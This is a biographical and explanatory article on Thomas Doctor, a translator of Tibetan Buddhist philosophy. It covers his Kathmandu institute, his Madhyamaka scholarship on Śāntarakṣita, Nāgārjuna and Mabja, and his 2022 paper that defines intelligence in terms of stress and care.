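# Thomas Doctor: a career in Buddhist philosophy, translation and AI research

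## Since 1989: training at a Kathmandu monastery and a university career

Thomas Hove Doctor is a Danish-trained scholar and translator of Tibetan Buddhist philosophy. He is Professor of Buddhist Studies and principal of Kathmandu University's Centre for Buddhist Studies, which shares its grounds with a working monastery in Nepal. He also directs the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS), a Kathmandu research group on Buddhism and the sciences of life and information, and advises 84000, a nonprofit that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English and publishes it free. According to 84000's *Thomas H. Doctor*, his role as adviser is to bring ideas from the canon into discussions of AI safety, ethics and AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals and values they should.

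Doctor's work translating medieval Tibetan commentaries is relevant to those discussions because people who argue about AI soon have to say what intelligence is and what sort of thing has a self, and Buddhist philosophers have argued about selves and minds for more than two thousand years. CSAS drew on the Buddhist figure of the bodhisattva, who seeks awakening for everyone's sake, to redefine intelligence in terms of care, as Religion News Service reported. In *What Buddhism Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence*, Doctor and Linkenhoker (2023) argued that people have to meet AI as a philosophical, moral and emotional matter as well as a practical one. Doctor's own teacher, the abbot Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche, said in a 2024 Buddhistdoor Global interview with both men, *Rangjung Yeshe Institute and the Future of Buddhist Studies*, that AI may well become more intelligent than people, but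 he doubted that it could be kind.

Most of the biographical detail about Doctor comes from organisations that employ him or publish his work. They praise him generously but give few dates.

### Kathmandu, Copenhagen and Lausanne

Doctor arrived from Denmark at Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling Monastery in Kathmandu in 1989, according to DharmaSun, a teaching platform that the monastery's wider community runs. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Welcome Dr. Thomas Doctor as the New Principal* and several other profiles say "since the late 1980s", which is consistent with that date. He became a close student of Chökyi Nyima, who later let him use a small cement house in the compound. Lamas and khenpos (senior monastic scholars) visited to chat or discuss obscure points of doctrine, and Doctor learned both spoken and classical Tibetan.

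That is a fond story from a friendly source, but the result isn't in doubt. He has translated at the monastery since 1993, according to Rangjung Yeshe Wiki's *Thomas Doctor*, an old profile that must date from about 2005 or 2006, since it includes a book then due out in 2006. His main teachers, in the same profile, were Tulku Urgyen Rinpoche, Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche and Chokling Rinpoche. ("Rinpoche" is an honorific for a revered teacher.)

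Chökyi Nyima also encouraged his foreign students to listen in on the monks' classes. Doctor told Buddhistdoor Global that some of them did, sitting at the back of the room. He was impressed by how willing the monks were to question the foundations of their own beliefs, which he said he had never encountered anywhere else. He had grown up with the idea that universities exist to teach critical thinking, and he found that the monastery taught it.

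Chökyi Nyima also urged him to go back to university, and Doctor took a BA and an MA at the University of Copenhagen. Rangjung Yeshe Institute gives the subject as Tibetan Studies, while 84000's *Dr. Thomas Doctor* and YHouse's *Thomas Doctor* give it as Tibetan and Sanskrit. The descriptions may differ only in wording, since Sanskrit is the language of the Indian texts behind the Tibetan ones. The profiles don't give the years of the degrees, but he had finished both by about 2006, because the old wiki profile already lists them.

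For his doctoral thesis at the University of Lausanne, *Ornament of Reason*, Doctor (2012) produced an annotated English translation of a twelfth-century Tibetan commentary on the main work of the Indian philosopher Nāgārjuna. Tom Tillemans, a specialist in Buddhist logic and theory of knowledge, supervised it. According to his Rangjung Yeshe Wiki profile, Doctor had earlier been preparing a dissertation on reason and truth in the Madhyamaka and tantric thought of the Nyingma, the Tibetan school to which the monastery's curriculum belongs. It is unclear why the topic changed.

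Doctor and his supervisor, Tom Tillemans, kept up a connection in Kathmandu. In Oral History of Tibetan Studies' *An interview with Tom Tillemans* (2019), Tillemans talked for about twelve minutes about meeting Doctor and how the "Cowherds", a group of scholars who write together about Buddhist philosophy, came to meet in the city every year. Tillemans was also a project editor for 84000.

### Building a university centre inside a monastery

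Well before his doctorate, Doctor helped set up Rangjung Yeshe Institute, where he would make his career. Chökyi Nyima established it on the monastery's grounds in 1997. Kathmandu University's *Agreement with Rangjung Yeshe Institute* (2021) describes it in legal terms as an educational non-governmental organisation. In its early years the institute ran a program of only four months a year, and it couldn't award recognised degrees without a university. Doctor told Buddhistdoor Global that he did much of the legwork for the agreement with Kathmandu University, together with "an old monk who knew everybody".

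The partnership probably began in 2001. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's own *About Us* gives that year, and Doctor, who was there, gives it for the signing. Lion's Roar's *Profile* and Tsadra Foundation's *Rangjung Yeshe Institute* give 2002. The university renewed the agreement in 2017, citing good feedback in its evaluations of 2012 and 2017.

Students at the centre learn from two kinds of teacher. Karin Meyers, who taught there from 2011 to 2018 and directed the master's program in Buddhist Studies for the last five of those years, described the arrangement in Stepien's *Buddhist Philosophy Worldwide* (2019), an American Philosophical Association newsletter. In the monastic half, a khenpo explains a classical Indian treatise aloud in Tibetan, drawing on several Tibetan commentaries, while a translator puts the lesson into English. Students then review the material with assistant teachers and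 write analytical essays. The monks memorise long stretches of text and hold formal debates, but the institute's students memorise much less, and most never learn the specialised vocabulary of debate.

Teachers with modern university training supply the other half. Undergraduates take a year of Buddhist history, then a course on how the basic doctrines developed, then one on method, which compares the academic study of Buddhism with monastic study. Meyers says the last course can get contentious because monastics, converts, people from Buddhist cultures and non-Buddhists take it together.

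The monastery's teaching relies heavily on Mipham (1846–1912), the scholar who did most to shape the modern curriculum of the Nyingma school. Doctor has translated one of his commentaries. Mipham treated two Indian schools, Madhyamaka and the mind-centred Yogācāra, as complementary. Western scholars have more often studied Madhyamaka through another Tibetan school, the Gelug, which interprets it more exclusively through the Indian commentator Candrakīrti. Readers who know about emptiness from Western books may therefore find the emphasis in Doctor's work unfamiliar.

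Meyers thought that the institute's students probably question their basic commitments more deeply than philosophy students at Western universities do, but conceded in a footnote that there was no data to support this. There is firmer evidence that the academic half of the training meets outside standards, since graduates have gone on to study at Berkeley, Harvard, Emory, Hamburg and Charles University in Prague. This doesn't show whether living in a religious community makes students better or worse at criticizing the religion. The institute openly compares itself to a divinity school and wants its graduates to be "scholar-practitioners". John Makransky, a theologian at Boston College who advises the institute, defended this approach in Tricycle, saying that some of Buddhist philosophy is arguably very hard to understand without an accompanying spiritual discipline.

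Doctor's own position is somewhere in between. He told Buddhistdoor Global that people with a Western education should force themselves to be skeptical about Buddhist teachings, "but skeptical in the right way", because it is easy to dismiss their value too quickly. He also said the institute needs the freedom to discuss whether its texts are authentic and what their actual history is, even though those questions can be demoralising.

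### From lecturer to principal

Doctor has worked at the centre since it opened. His job titles have to be pieced together from mostly undated profiles. The publisher's note on Doctor in his monograph on Madhyamaka in Tibet, *Reason and Experience in Tibetan Buddhism*, describes him as a lecturer with a recent doctorate. YHouse lists him as a research scholar. He was an associate professor by the time of Shedrub's *Madhyamaka*, an announcement of an online course. The course began over Zoom on Monday 17 May, which points to 2021.

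It is less clear when he became a full professor. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Fundamental Verses on the Middle Way*, a course announcement from 2023, calls him "Professor Doctor", but this may have been a courtesy. He has been principal since the beginning of 2024 and oversees the programs with the director of studies, Julia Stenzel. The newer version of 84000's *Dr. Thomas Doctor* credits him with more than two decades of academic leadership. He helped found the centre and has been there for about that long, but his recorded posts before 2024 were in teaching and research.

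Doctor has mainly taught Madhyamaka. The 2021 course, which Chökyi Nyima had "emphatically requested", was free and open to anyone. It had six two-hour sessions, and recordings were planned in Chinese, Nepali, Russian and Vietnamese. In 2023 Doctor taught Nāgārjuna's main work over two semesters, with classes twice a week in the second. According to an earlier institute profile, preserved in Tsadra Foundation's *Thomas Doctor*, he also taught several courses on the MA program. As principal, he wants more work across disciplines, including psychology and environmental studies, and a journal for faculty and student research.

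### No-self, emptiness, Madhyamaka and the bodhisattva

Four ideas from this curriculum run through everything Doctor has written, including the work on AI.

No-self is the Buddhist claim that no single, lasting, controlling self can be found in a person. The standard illustration comes from the *Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue in which the monk Nāgasena asks a king who has come by chariot whether the chariot is its axle, its wheels or its yoke. The king says no each time, and agrees that the chariot isn't something separate from its parts either. "Chariot" is a convenient name for parts arranged to work together. Nāgasena says the same of his own name, because there is a body with feelings, thoughts and awareness, but no owner behind them. The king could still travel by chariot, and in the same way Buddhists who deny the self still talk about people, who make promises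 and feel pain.

Buddhists have disagreed about how far to take the teaching of no-self. One early school held that persons are in some sense real, and students at the institute read the philosopher Vasubandhu's refutation of it. They also read one of the Buddha's discourses on no-self alongside modern interpretations by a meditation teacher, a textual historian and an analytic philosopher, and Meyers has them compare the interpreters' aims.

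Emptiness (śūnyatā) extends the analysis of the chariot to its parts, such as the wheels. It means that things have no independent, intrinsic nature and exist only in dependence on other things. Many earlier Buddhist thinkers analyzed the chariot into basic elements that they regarded as real. Nāgārjuna, writing around the second century, argued that everything is empty, including those elements. A sprout, for example, needs a seed, water and warmth. If it had an intrinsic nature, it would need none of them, and it could never begin, grow or die. The sprout can therefore grow only because it is empty.

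Nāgārjuna applied this sort of argument to one topic after another. The sixth chapter of his main work, where Doctor's class resumed in the autumn of 2023, is about desire and the person who desires. Nobody is a desirer before having a desire, and no desire exists before someone has it, so neither has an independent nature.

Madhyamaka, the "Middle Way", is the school founded on Nāgārjuna's works. It holds that nothing exists by its own nature, and it takes a middle position between the belief that things exist independently and the belief that they don't exist at all. A banknote can serve as a modern example. Nothing in the paper makes it worth a loaf of bread, but it buys the bread because of what banks and bakers do. Concluding that the money is unreal is as big a mistake as looking for its value in the ink.

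Critics have called this nihilism since Nāgārjuna's own day, and he answers them in his twenty-fourth chapter. The opponent there objects that if everything is empty, then suffering, its end and the Buddhist path don't exist either. Nāgārjuna replies that a path makes sense only if everything is empty, because nobody could end suffering that had a fixed nature of its own. This works if "empty" means "dependent" but not if it means "nonexistent", and much later Madhyamaka argument is about keeping the two meanings apart. Doctor also sees emptiness as a matter of experience. He told Buddhistdoor Global that studying it closely can give people, surprisingly quickly, a real sense that they are all in the same situation.

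A bodhisattva is someone committed to reaching full awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings, including animals and enemies. The bodhisattva vow states that commitment. First-year students at the institute encounter the vow in the *Way of the Bodhisattva* by the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva. One of the book's best-known verses expresses a wish to remain as long as space and living beings last, to clear away the world's suffering.

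Śāntideva also argues for the vow from no-self. He rejects the idea that each person should look after only their own pain, since the hand pulls a thorn out of the foot even though the foot's pain isn't the hand's. If no lasting self owns the suffering, the distinction between "mine" and "yours" can't matter morally as much as people think. An obvious objection is that if nobody owns suffering, it is hard to see why anybody should remove it. Śāntideva replies that everyone already agrees suffering should be prevented, at least their own. If it should be prevented at all, then all of it should be. Otherwise, a person has no more reason to prevent their own suffering than anyone else's.

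## 2004 onwards: translations and research on Madhyamaka

Doctor's first large translation was Mipham's *Speech of Delight* (2004), which the American publisher Snow Lion released in September 2004. It is a commentary on the *Ornament of the Middle Way*, a 97-verse poem by the eighth-century Indian philosopher Śāntarakṣita. The Indian edition of the commentary, Mipham's *The Middle Way* (2014), has 801 pages, and the latest paperback, Mipham (2025), has 808. Doctor had worked on at least one earlier book. National Taiwan University's *Doctor, Thomas* (2012), a library bibliography, lists him with Ken Holmes on a 2002 commentary on Śāntideva by the Tibetan teacher Khenchen Thrangu Rinpoche.

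Madhyamaka grew through commentaries on Nāgārjuna, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Madhyamaka Buddhist Philosophy* explains. The commentators disagreed about what he meant and which philosophical tools suited his project, so much of the school's original thinking is in their commentaries.

Tillemans called the translation "readable and reliable" in an endorsement for *Speech of Delight*. He is well qualified to judge, but he also supervised Doctor's doctorate, and publishers print only favourable endorsements.

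### Neither one nor many

Śāntarakṣita is famous for a single argument about what ultimately exists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntarakṣita*, but he didn't invent it. He and Śrīgupta, an earlier Madhyamaka philosopher, opened their treatises with nearly the same verse, according to the encyclopedia's entry on Śrīgupta. In Śāntarakṣita's version, which survives in Sanskrit and Tibetan, the things Buddhists and their opponents talk about have no intrinsic nature because they are neither one nor many, like a reflection.

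Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever truly exists, by its own nature, must be either one thing or many things.
2. Nothing with parts is truly one.
3. Everything turns out to have parts.
4. Without true ones there is no true many, because "many" just means several ones.
5. So nothing truly exists by its own nature.

A clay cup looks like one thing, but its rim is chipped and its base isn't. If the cup were truly one thing, it would have to be both chipped and unchipped. Saying that only part of it is chipped concedes that it has parts. The cup might instead be many things, such as a rim, a base and a handle. But the handle has a top and a bottom, so it isn't truly one thing either.

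Śāntarakṣita argues that even the smallest particles of clay are not truly "one". If a particle faces the neighbour on its left with one side and the neighbour on its right with another, it has sides, and so it has parts. If it faces both with the same side, the neighbours are in the same place, and no number of particles could add up to a cup. Since there is no true "one" at any level, there can be no true "many" either.

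The argument also applies to minds. Suppose someone sees a red and blue carpet. If their awareness is a single thing, it is hard to see how it can contain two colours. If there is one awareness for each colour, none of them is an awareness of the whole carpet, and each patch of colour still has a left and a right half, so the problem recurs. This matters because Śāntarakṣita borrowed from Yogācāra the idea that perceived objects aren't outside the mind, then denied that the mind has an intrinsic nature either. He also applied the argument to eternal causes, such as a creator god. A god who makes one thing today and another tomorrow is in a different state each day, so he isn't one unchanging thing.

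Tillemans, in the same endorsement, admired the poem for treating every rival theory of what exists, Buddhist or not, as a failed attempt to solve problems about parts and wholes. The poem's case therefore depends heavily on its claims about parts and wholes. The Nyāya philosophers, the Buddhists' main Hindu opponents in logic, would have rejected the second premise because they thought a whole is a real thing distinct from its parts. Some modern metaphysicians would reject the fourth because they think matter might be endlessly divisible, with no smallest unit, and still be real.

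The argument's strength depends on what "truly exists" means. If it means existing independently, the second premise is very plausible, since a cup can't exist without its clay. But then an opponent can accept the conclusion and still believe in cups. Śāntarakṣita wouldn't object, because he also believed that cups exist conventionally. He adopted Śrīgupta's view that a conventionally real thing, such as a cup that holds tea, satisfies people only as long as they don't analyze what it is in itself.

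A reader might still find all this unconvincing. In *How Do Mādhyamikas Think?*, an essay published by Wisdom Experience, Tillemans argued that this is no reason to dismiss Madhyamaka, just as few people would reject all of Descartes's philosophy because his ontological argument for God fails. The comparison is fair, though Śāntarakṣita relies far more on this one argument than Descartes does on his.

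### Nāgārjuna on where things come from

Doctor's next major Madhyamaka translation was of the school's founding text, Nāgārjuna's *Root of the Middle Way*, with a commentary by Mabja Jangchub Tsöndrü, a Tibetan who died in 1185. Snow Lion published it as *Ornament of Reason* in April 2011, a year before the date of the Lausanne thesis. The publisher credited the translation to the Dharmachakra Translation Committee, a group based at the monastery, but José Cabezón and Georges Dreyfus, two American professors who endorsed the book, both named Doctor as the translator. Cabezón praised it for avoiding jargon and invented words, which is rare in this field.

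Nāgārjuna asks simple questions, such as whether the eye sees and whether fire burns fuel, and finds that the obvious answers can't be defended. He begins with how things come to exist, claiming in his first verse of argument that nothing anywhere arises from itself, from something else, from both, or without a cause. He gives few reasons there, and later commentators supplied most of them.

The Sāṃkhya school of Hindu philosophy held that an effect already exists in its cause, so yogurt is there in the milk before anyone makes it. Buddhapālita, who wrote around 500, replied that yogurt which already exists has no need to arise. If existing things did need to arise, they would go on arising forever. A Sāṃkhya philosopher could answer that the yogurt was hidden and has now become visible. But its visibility is new, which raises the same question of whether an effect exists before it arises.

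Candrakīrti, writing around 600, objected to the common-sense view that yogurt arises from something other than itself, namely milk. He argued that if milk and yogurt each had their own independent nature, milk would be as foreign to yogurt as coal is. If yogurt could still arise from milk, it should also be able to arise from coal, and thick darkness from a flame. He also argued that two things can be "other" than each other only if both exist, and while there is milk there isn't yet any yogurt.

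The view that yogurt comes partly from itself and partly from something else has the problems of both views. If yogurt arose without any cause, it could appear anywhere at any time, and people wouldn't need milk to make it.

The most important step is the attack on arising from something else. An obvious response is that milk has a power to become yogurt and coal doesn't. Candrakīrti's objection fails if "other" only means "distinct", because distinct things cause one another all the time. It is much stronger if "other" means "having its own independent nature". To say that milk can become yogurt is to describe it by what it does with bacteria and warmth, and a thing that has to be described that way isn't independent. So Nāgārjuna has a strong case against independent natures, but not against ordinary causation.

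Madhyamaka philosophers understood it this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the Indian school, they all accepted some version of the two truths. On this view, it is conventionally true that milk turns into yogurt, but ultimately nothing arises, because nothing has an intrinsic nature.

Buddhapālita and Bhāvaviveka disagreed about how to argue that things lack intrinsic natures. Buddhapālita only drew absurd consequences from his opponents' beliefs. Bhāvaviveka, around 550, thought that a serious philosopher should prove the point with formal inferences of his own. Candrakīrti sided with Buddhapālita. He argued that a formal inference needs premises that both parties know to be true about the same object, and that someone who believes in intrinsic natures shares no such object with someone who doesn't.

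### Mabja's problem: knowledge without natures

That dispute raised an awkward question about knowledge, and Doctor's own research is mainly about how Mabja answered it. Buddhist logicians, following the seventh-century philosopher Dharmakīrti, recognised two means of knowledge (pramāṇa), perception and inference. Someone who sees smoke on a hill, for example, can infer a fire. For Dharmakīrti this inference works "by the force of fact", because smoke by its nature depends on fire and so guarantees that there is one.

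A philosopher who denies that things have natures of their own seems to lose the guarantee that means of knowledge are reliable. Nāgārjuna had already asked what certifies a means of knowledge. If another means of knowledge does, that one needs certifying too, and so on without end. If nothing does, the logicians have dropped their own demand for proof. But his opponents could reasonably ask how he knows that everything is empty if there are no reliable means of knowledge.

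Scholars in twelfth-century Tibet disagreed about means of knowledge, and Mabja had teachers on both sides. Patsab Nyima Drak, who translated Candrakīrti's work into Tibetan, and the Indian scholar Jayānanda rejected means of knowledge altogether. Chapa Chökyi Senge, a celebrated logician at Sangphu monastery, accepted them but rejected Candrakīrti's views. Mabja wanted to keep both Candrakīrti's views and means of knowledge.

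Doctor presented his work on this at a Buddhist studies congress in Atlanta in June 2008 and published it as a 23-page article, "In pursuit of transparent means of knowledge" (Doctor 2010). He developed the subject further in a monograph, *Reason and Experience in Tibetan Buddhism*, which Routledge published with a 2014 copyright date. The monograph covers Mabja's life, ideas, teachers and heirs, and ends with a translation of another of Mabja's works, *The Appearance of Reality*.

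In Doctor's reading, Mabja followed Candrakīrti on emptiness but thought that means of knowledge were both possible and necessary. In *Madhyamaka in 12th Century Tibet*, a review of the monograph, Krug (2016) described Mabja's position as a radical fallibilism about appearances, meaning that any judgment about how things appear could be wrong. Mabja denied that perception or inference ever works by the force of fact. He accepted them as part of conventional truth because they rest on an experience people have before any philosophical analysis, that things happen in dependence on other things.

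On this account the villager is still right to fetch water. Everyone has seen smoke come from fires, and nobody needs a theory of what smoke is in itself. If the villager climbs the hill and finds mist, ordinary experience has shown that the inference was wrong. An argument for emptiness can also start from what people already accept, in this case about cups and yogurt, so it doesn't need a foundation that it would then undermine.

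A critic could object that this makes knowledge a matter of popular opinion. If whatever people accept before analysis counts as true, a village that believes the earth is flat knows that it is flat. Mabja can partly answer this, because conventional beliefs can correct one another. Belief in a flat earth, for example, conflicts with observations such as ships sinking below the horizon. He can also explain why some beliefs work better than others, since smoke really does depend on fire and Madhyamaka affirms dependence. It is less clear what he could say about an error that no further experience would expose.

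If everyday knowledge lasts only until somebody analyzes it, it is also hard to say what a buddha, who has finished the analysis, still knows. Krug reported that Mabja stayed radically agnostic about the nature and status of buddhahood. This fits the rest of Mabja's position, because he rests knowledge on ordinary experience, which offers little evidence about a mind beyond it.

### What other scholars have made of Mabja

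The publisher described Mabja's thought as "barely known but tremendously influential". "Barely known" needs qualifying, because Williams had studied Mabja's Madhyamaka long before Doctor did, in *Rma bya pa Byang chub brtson 'grus*, and summarised the work at a symposium in Hungary in 1984. Doctor, however, could work from newly discovered texts.

The second half has better support. Doctor argued that Tsongkhapa, the founder of the Gelug school, largely restated Mabja when he criticized Madhyamaka philosophers who rely on independent inferences. Śākya Chokden, a fifteenth-century critic of Tsongkhapa, had already made the same charge. Gorampa, another of Tsongkhapa's critics, copied passages from *Ornament of Reason* without naming the source. Mikyö Dorje, the eighth Karmapa, named Mabja as his main Tibetan authority on the two truths. These men disagreed bitterly with one another, but evidently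 they all drew on Mabja's arguments and adapted them to their own ends.

Scholars still disagree about whether Candrakīrti leaves room for any theory of knowledge. Some think that rejecting the logicians' foundations forced him to give up all theories of perception. Thakchoe argued in *Candrakīrti's theory of perception* that he can have one without foundations. This is similar to Mabja's solution, though Thakchoe reached it from the Indian texts. His argument makes the position Doctor attributes to Mabja look like a reasonable reading of Candrakīrti, though it doesn't prove that Doctor interprets Mabja correctly.

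Thakchoe and Doctor later worked together in the Yakherds, a group of ten scholars that also included Cabezón and the philosopher Jay Garfield. Garfield explained in *Knowing Knowledge* (2020), a paper from the project, that the group studied the polemics that followed an attack on Tsongkhapa by the fifteenth-century translator Taktsang Lotsawa. Tsongkhapa held that a follower of Candrakīrti can accept means of knowledge conventionally. Taktsang thought this reintroduced intrinsic natures. Mabja had faced the same problem three centuries earlier. Doctor published an article about Taktsang's side of the dispute in *Philosophy East and West* in 2020.

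The following year Doctor connected Mabja's thought with modern philosophy of science in an article in the *Journal of Buddhist Philosophy*, in which he asks whether Madhyamaka might be a "stance". The term comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued that empiricism is best understood as a set of attitudes and commitments about how to inquire. If empiricism is instead the factual claim that all knowledge comes from experience, it is hard to justify by its own standard. Madhyamaka has a similar difficulty, since "everything is empty" sounds like a claim about how things ultimately are, yet Nāgārjuna said that he had no thesis to defend. If Madhyamaka is a stance, he could have meant this literally. However, an opponent who doesn't share the stance may see no reason to adopt it, whereas an argument is at least meant to provide one.

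### Sūtras and tantras for 84000

Alongside this research, Doctor has translated scriptures as a member of the Dharmachakra Translation Committee. Chökyi Nyima founded it in 2006 to coordinate the translators coming out of the institute, according to *Dharmachakra Translation Committee* by Tsadra Foundation, which has funded the committee since 2007. According to 84000, Doctor has contributed translations of sūtras and tantras since its project began.

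Establishing which translations are Thomas Doctor's takes some care, because the committee is usually credited as a whole and includes many other translators. The acknowledgments to one of its sūtras, for instance, name Jordi Roig as the translator. Thomas can also be confused with Dr. Andreas Doctor, who directs the committee and is editorial co-director of 84000, according to Tsadra Foundation's *Andreas Doctor*. Andreas checks and edits many of the translations, so his name appears in the acknowledgments of texts that other people translated.

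Thomas Doctor translated *The Application of Mindfulness of the Sacred Dharma* with help from Benjamin Collet-Cassart and Timothy Hinkle, and wrote the introduction. Andreas checked the translation against the Tibetan. The sūtra fills 2,158 Tibetan pages, more than any other in the general sūtra section of the Degé Kangyur, an eighteenth-century edition of the canon. When 84000 announced this first English translation in *A Historic Publication*, Andreas explained to readers why the book mattered.

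The sūtra dates from somewhere between 150 and 400. Some newly ordained monks meet followers of another religion, who point out that they too condemn killing, theft and lying, and ask what is so special about the Buddha. The monks have no answer. The Buddha's reply takes up the rest of the book. He describes an unnamed meditating monk who sees how people's actions lead them to be reborn in hells and heavens. Much of the reply is closely argued moral classification. Killing, for example, means knowingly taking the life of a being one recognises as sentient. The list of people who incur no stain includes someone who kills ants unwittingly, someone who accidentally gives a patient the wrong medicine, and a mother who beats her child to death while disciplining it.

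The only known Sanskrit manuscript is supposedly in Lhasa, where access is highly restricted, so Doctor and his colleagues translated mainly from the Tibetan, with partial Sanskrit editions that other scholars lent them. He wrote that they couldn't study the textual variants as closely as specialists would expect, and he apologised for any errors. He also noticed that the tour of the heavens breaks off abruptly. Because the older Chinese translation breaks off too, he inferred that any missing text disappeared very early.

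A citation in the Tsadra Foundation's library names Doctor as the translator of *The Jewel Cloud* (2022), said to be one of the first scriptures that Tibetans translated. In it, bodhisattvas from a distant world come to honour the Buddha for vowing to free beings in a much more troubled one, and their leader questions him about the bodhisattva's path. The Buddha gives many of his answers in sets of ten. The foundation's *Category:Doctor, T* also credits Doctor with translating *The Good Eon*, on the buddhas of the present age, and a sūtra on the Buddha's wisdom known for short as *The Precious Discourse*.

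A profile on DharmaSun lists Doctor's translations of tantras, which teach ritual and meditative practices. These are a practice manual of the goddess Kurukullā and the *Hevajra Tantra*, with a Tibetan commentary by Ngog Zhedang Dorje. The profile also lists three treatises attributed to Maitreya, the future buddha, which are central to Yogācāra. Doctor translated each with commentaries by Mipham and another Tibetan scholar, Khenchen Shenga, so his work covers both of the Indian schools that Mipham wanted to reconcile.

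## Up to 2022: the move into AI and biology, and the paper with Michael Levin

Doctor's move into AI research seems to have begun at YHouse, a Manhattan research institute on the nature of awareness. The astrophysicist Piet Hut co-founded YHouse, which ran weekly talks, workshops and social events from the fall of 2016. The institute listed Doctor as a researcher interested in the "elusive, deceptive, but nonetheless real interface of science, philosophy, and religion".

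YHouse also listed Olaf Witkowski as its "Research Architect". He works on artificial life, simulating living systems on computers to learn how cognition and cooperation begin. The institute is the most likely place for Doctor and Witkowski to have met, but its profiles contain no record of a meeting. Witkowski attended a YHouse lunch talk on science and contemplation in March 2018, but Doctor isn't on the list of six attendees.

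### A grant and a research centre

Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds research on what it calls "Big Questions", supported a joint project through its Diverse Intelligences programme. According to the foundation's page for the project, *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance*, grant 0470 gave $233,496 to the Rangjung Yeshe Institute Foundation for work that Doctor would direct from 1 March 2020 to 1 August 2022. The plan was to write a "translational handbook" that paired Buddhist concepts with practical problems in AI, such as moral decisions and unexpected consequences. The page lists a journal article as the project's result.

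Rangjung Yeshe Institute in Kathmandu agreed to host the new group, CSAS. Its *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves* introduced a team of four, with Doctor as director. The lead research scientists were Witkowski, by then research director at Cross Labs in Kyoto, and Elizaveta Solomonova, a cognitive scientist at McGill University who studies sleep and dreaming. Bill Duane, who had spent 12 years at Google, at one point as its "Superintendent of Well-Being", led strategy. *Is the Future of AI Buddhist* (2021), a podcast from the law firm Perkins Coie, introduced Duane as a practising Buddhist.

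The four held a free webinar on Tuesday 17 and Wednesday 18 November, which must have been in 2020. The first evening was about what the absence of essences means for cognitive science and AI, and the second was about emptiness and compassion.

Doctor's title at CSAS has always been director, so "founding director" is a fair description of him. He probably wasn't the only founder, since PhilPeople's page on Olaf Witkowski lists him as a co-founder.

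Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, wasn't on the first team, and there is no public account of how he joined. According to the Mandalas.life directory entry *About Center for the Study of Apparent Selves*, the group started with Buddhism and AI and added biology later, which is consistent with Levin joining later. By May 2022 Levin was a co-author of the group's main paper.

### Stress, care and intelligence

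*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal *Entropy*, starts from a practical problem. Bioengineers can now make living things with no evolutionary history of their own, such as xenobots, tiny organisms built from frog skin cells. Someone who comes across a new kind of fish has a rough idea of what it can do because they know about other fish, but they have no such guide for a xenobot or a piece of software.

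The group wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for anything, whatever it was made of. They built it from three definitions:

- **Stress** is the gap between current conditions and optimal ones.
- **Care** is concern for relieving stress.
- **Intelligence** is the degree of an agent's capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it.

A bacterium that is short of sugar is under stress in this sense. It cares insofar as it spends energy to get more, and it is intelligent insofar as it can detect the shortage and find sugar even when its surroundings change.

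The definitions also apply easily to machines. When engineers train a program to recognise cats in photographs, a "loss function" measures the distance between the program's answers and the right ones, and training reduces that distance. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, negative reward serves the same purpose.

But Doctor and colleagues also used "stress" to translate *duḥkha*, the Buddhist term usually translated as "suffering", and described it as essentially unhappiness. A gap between two numbers isn't unhappiness. A program that mistakes dogs for cats has a high loss, but that is no reason to think it is unhappy. The translation works well for people, whose unmet wants often make them unhappy. Applying it to bacteria and software assumes that they can suffer, which is one of the things people most want to find out about them.

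Levin contributed the cognitive light cone, a way of comparing agents by the size of their goals. In physics, a light cone marks out what light from an event could reach. Levin's version has space on one axis and time on the other, and marks the extent of the largest goal the agent can pursue. A bacterium's goals cover nearby sugar over a short time. A dog's are larger, but a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work for things that will happen after they die.

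The paper's most concrete evidence is about how goals grow. Neighbouring cells can connect through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from inside one cell to inside another. If an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, some of the calcium flows into the next. Nothing marks where the calcium came from, so the second cell reacts as if the injury were its own. Connected cells can't easily exploit one another, because harm to one soon reaches the rest. Together they can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as building a hand with the right number of fingers. If the connections fail, the cells may go back to looking after themselves and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings, which is how the group describes cancer.

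In their account, the cells are as selfish as before, but the self they serve has grown. This is an attractive parallel with Buddhist ideas about the self. However, the joined cells gain shared information and more processing power along with a larger goal. The example therefore shows that an agent's capability and the range of what it cares about can grow together, but not that caring about more makes it more capable.

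### Two light cones and a game of chess

Since agents can care about things they can't affect, Doctor and colleagues drew two cones for each agent. The physical light cone contains the states the agent can reach from its present state and the past states that could have led to it. The care light cone contains the states the agent cares about, whether or not it can reach them.

They explained the difference with chess. Each point in the diagram is a position on the board, and the physical cone contains every position that legal moves could lead to. The care cone contains positions that matter to the player, such as checkmates. Suppose a player hopes for a ladder mate, which uses rooks or a queen to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. If those pieces are gone and no pawn is left to promote, the player cares about something out of reach. A reachable winning position that the player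 can't see, perhaps twenty moves away, is inside the physical cone but outside the care cone.

The second case is odd because a beginner who misses a win twenty moves ahead doesn't care less about winning than a grandmaster who finds it. The beginner just can't calculate that far. The group also wrote that a perfect player's care cone would cover every possible position, which again describes foresight. So the example links care to intelligence partly by counting the ability to look ahead as care.

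They also noted that chess skill isn't always transitive: A may usually beat B, and B may usually beat C, without A usually beating C. This complicates their hope of comparing all intelligences directly by the size of their goals, because a single scale always gives a consistent ranking and chess players can't always be ranked that way.

### Why the vow makes care infinite

In the paper's argument, the bodhisattva vow is a way to enlarge the care cone on purpose. An engineer planning journeys to distant galaxies many generations from now, for example, has enormous but finite concerns. If the engineer then vows to help every sentient being, wherever and whenever it lives, those concerns have no outer limit. They also include the past, because helping beings skilfully requires knowing how they got into trouble.

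Nothing else about the engineer has to change, and Doctor and colleagues conceded that someone who takes the vow probably won't notice any difference after the ceremony. They drew the new bodhisattva as an ordinary human physical cone inside an unlimited sphere of care. In their model, care "translates into intelligence", so they concluded that infinite care opens the way to infinite intelligence. They offered this as a reason Buddhist tradition calls the first expression of universal care "the root of omniscience".

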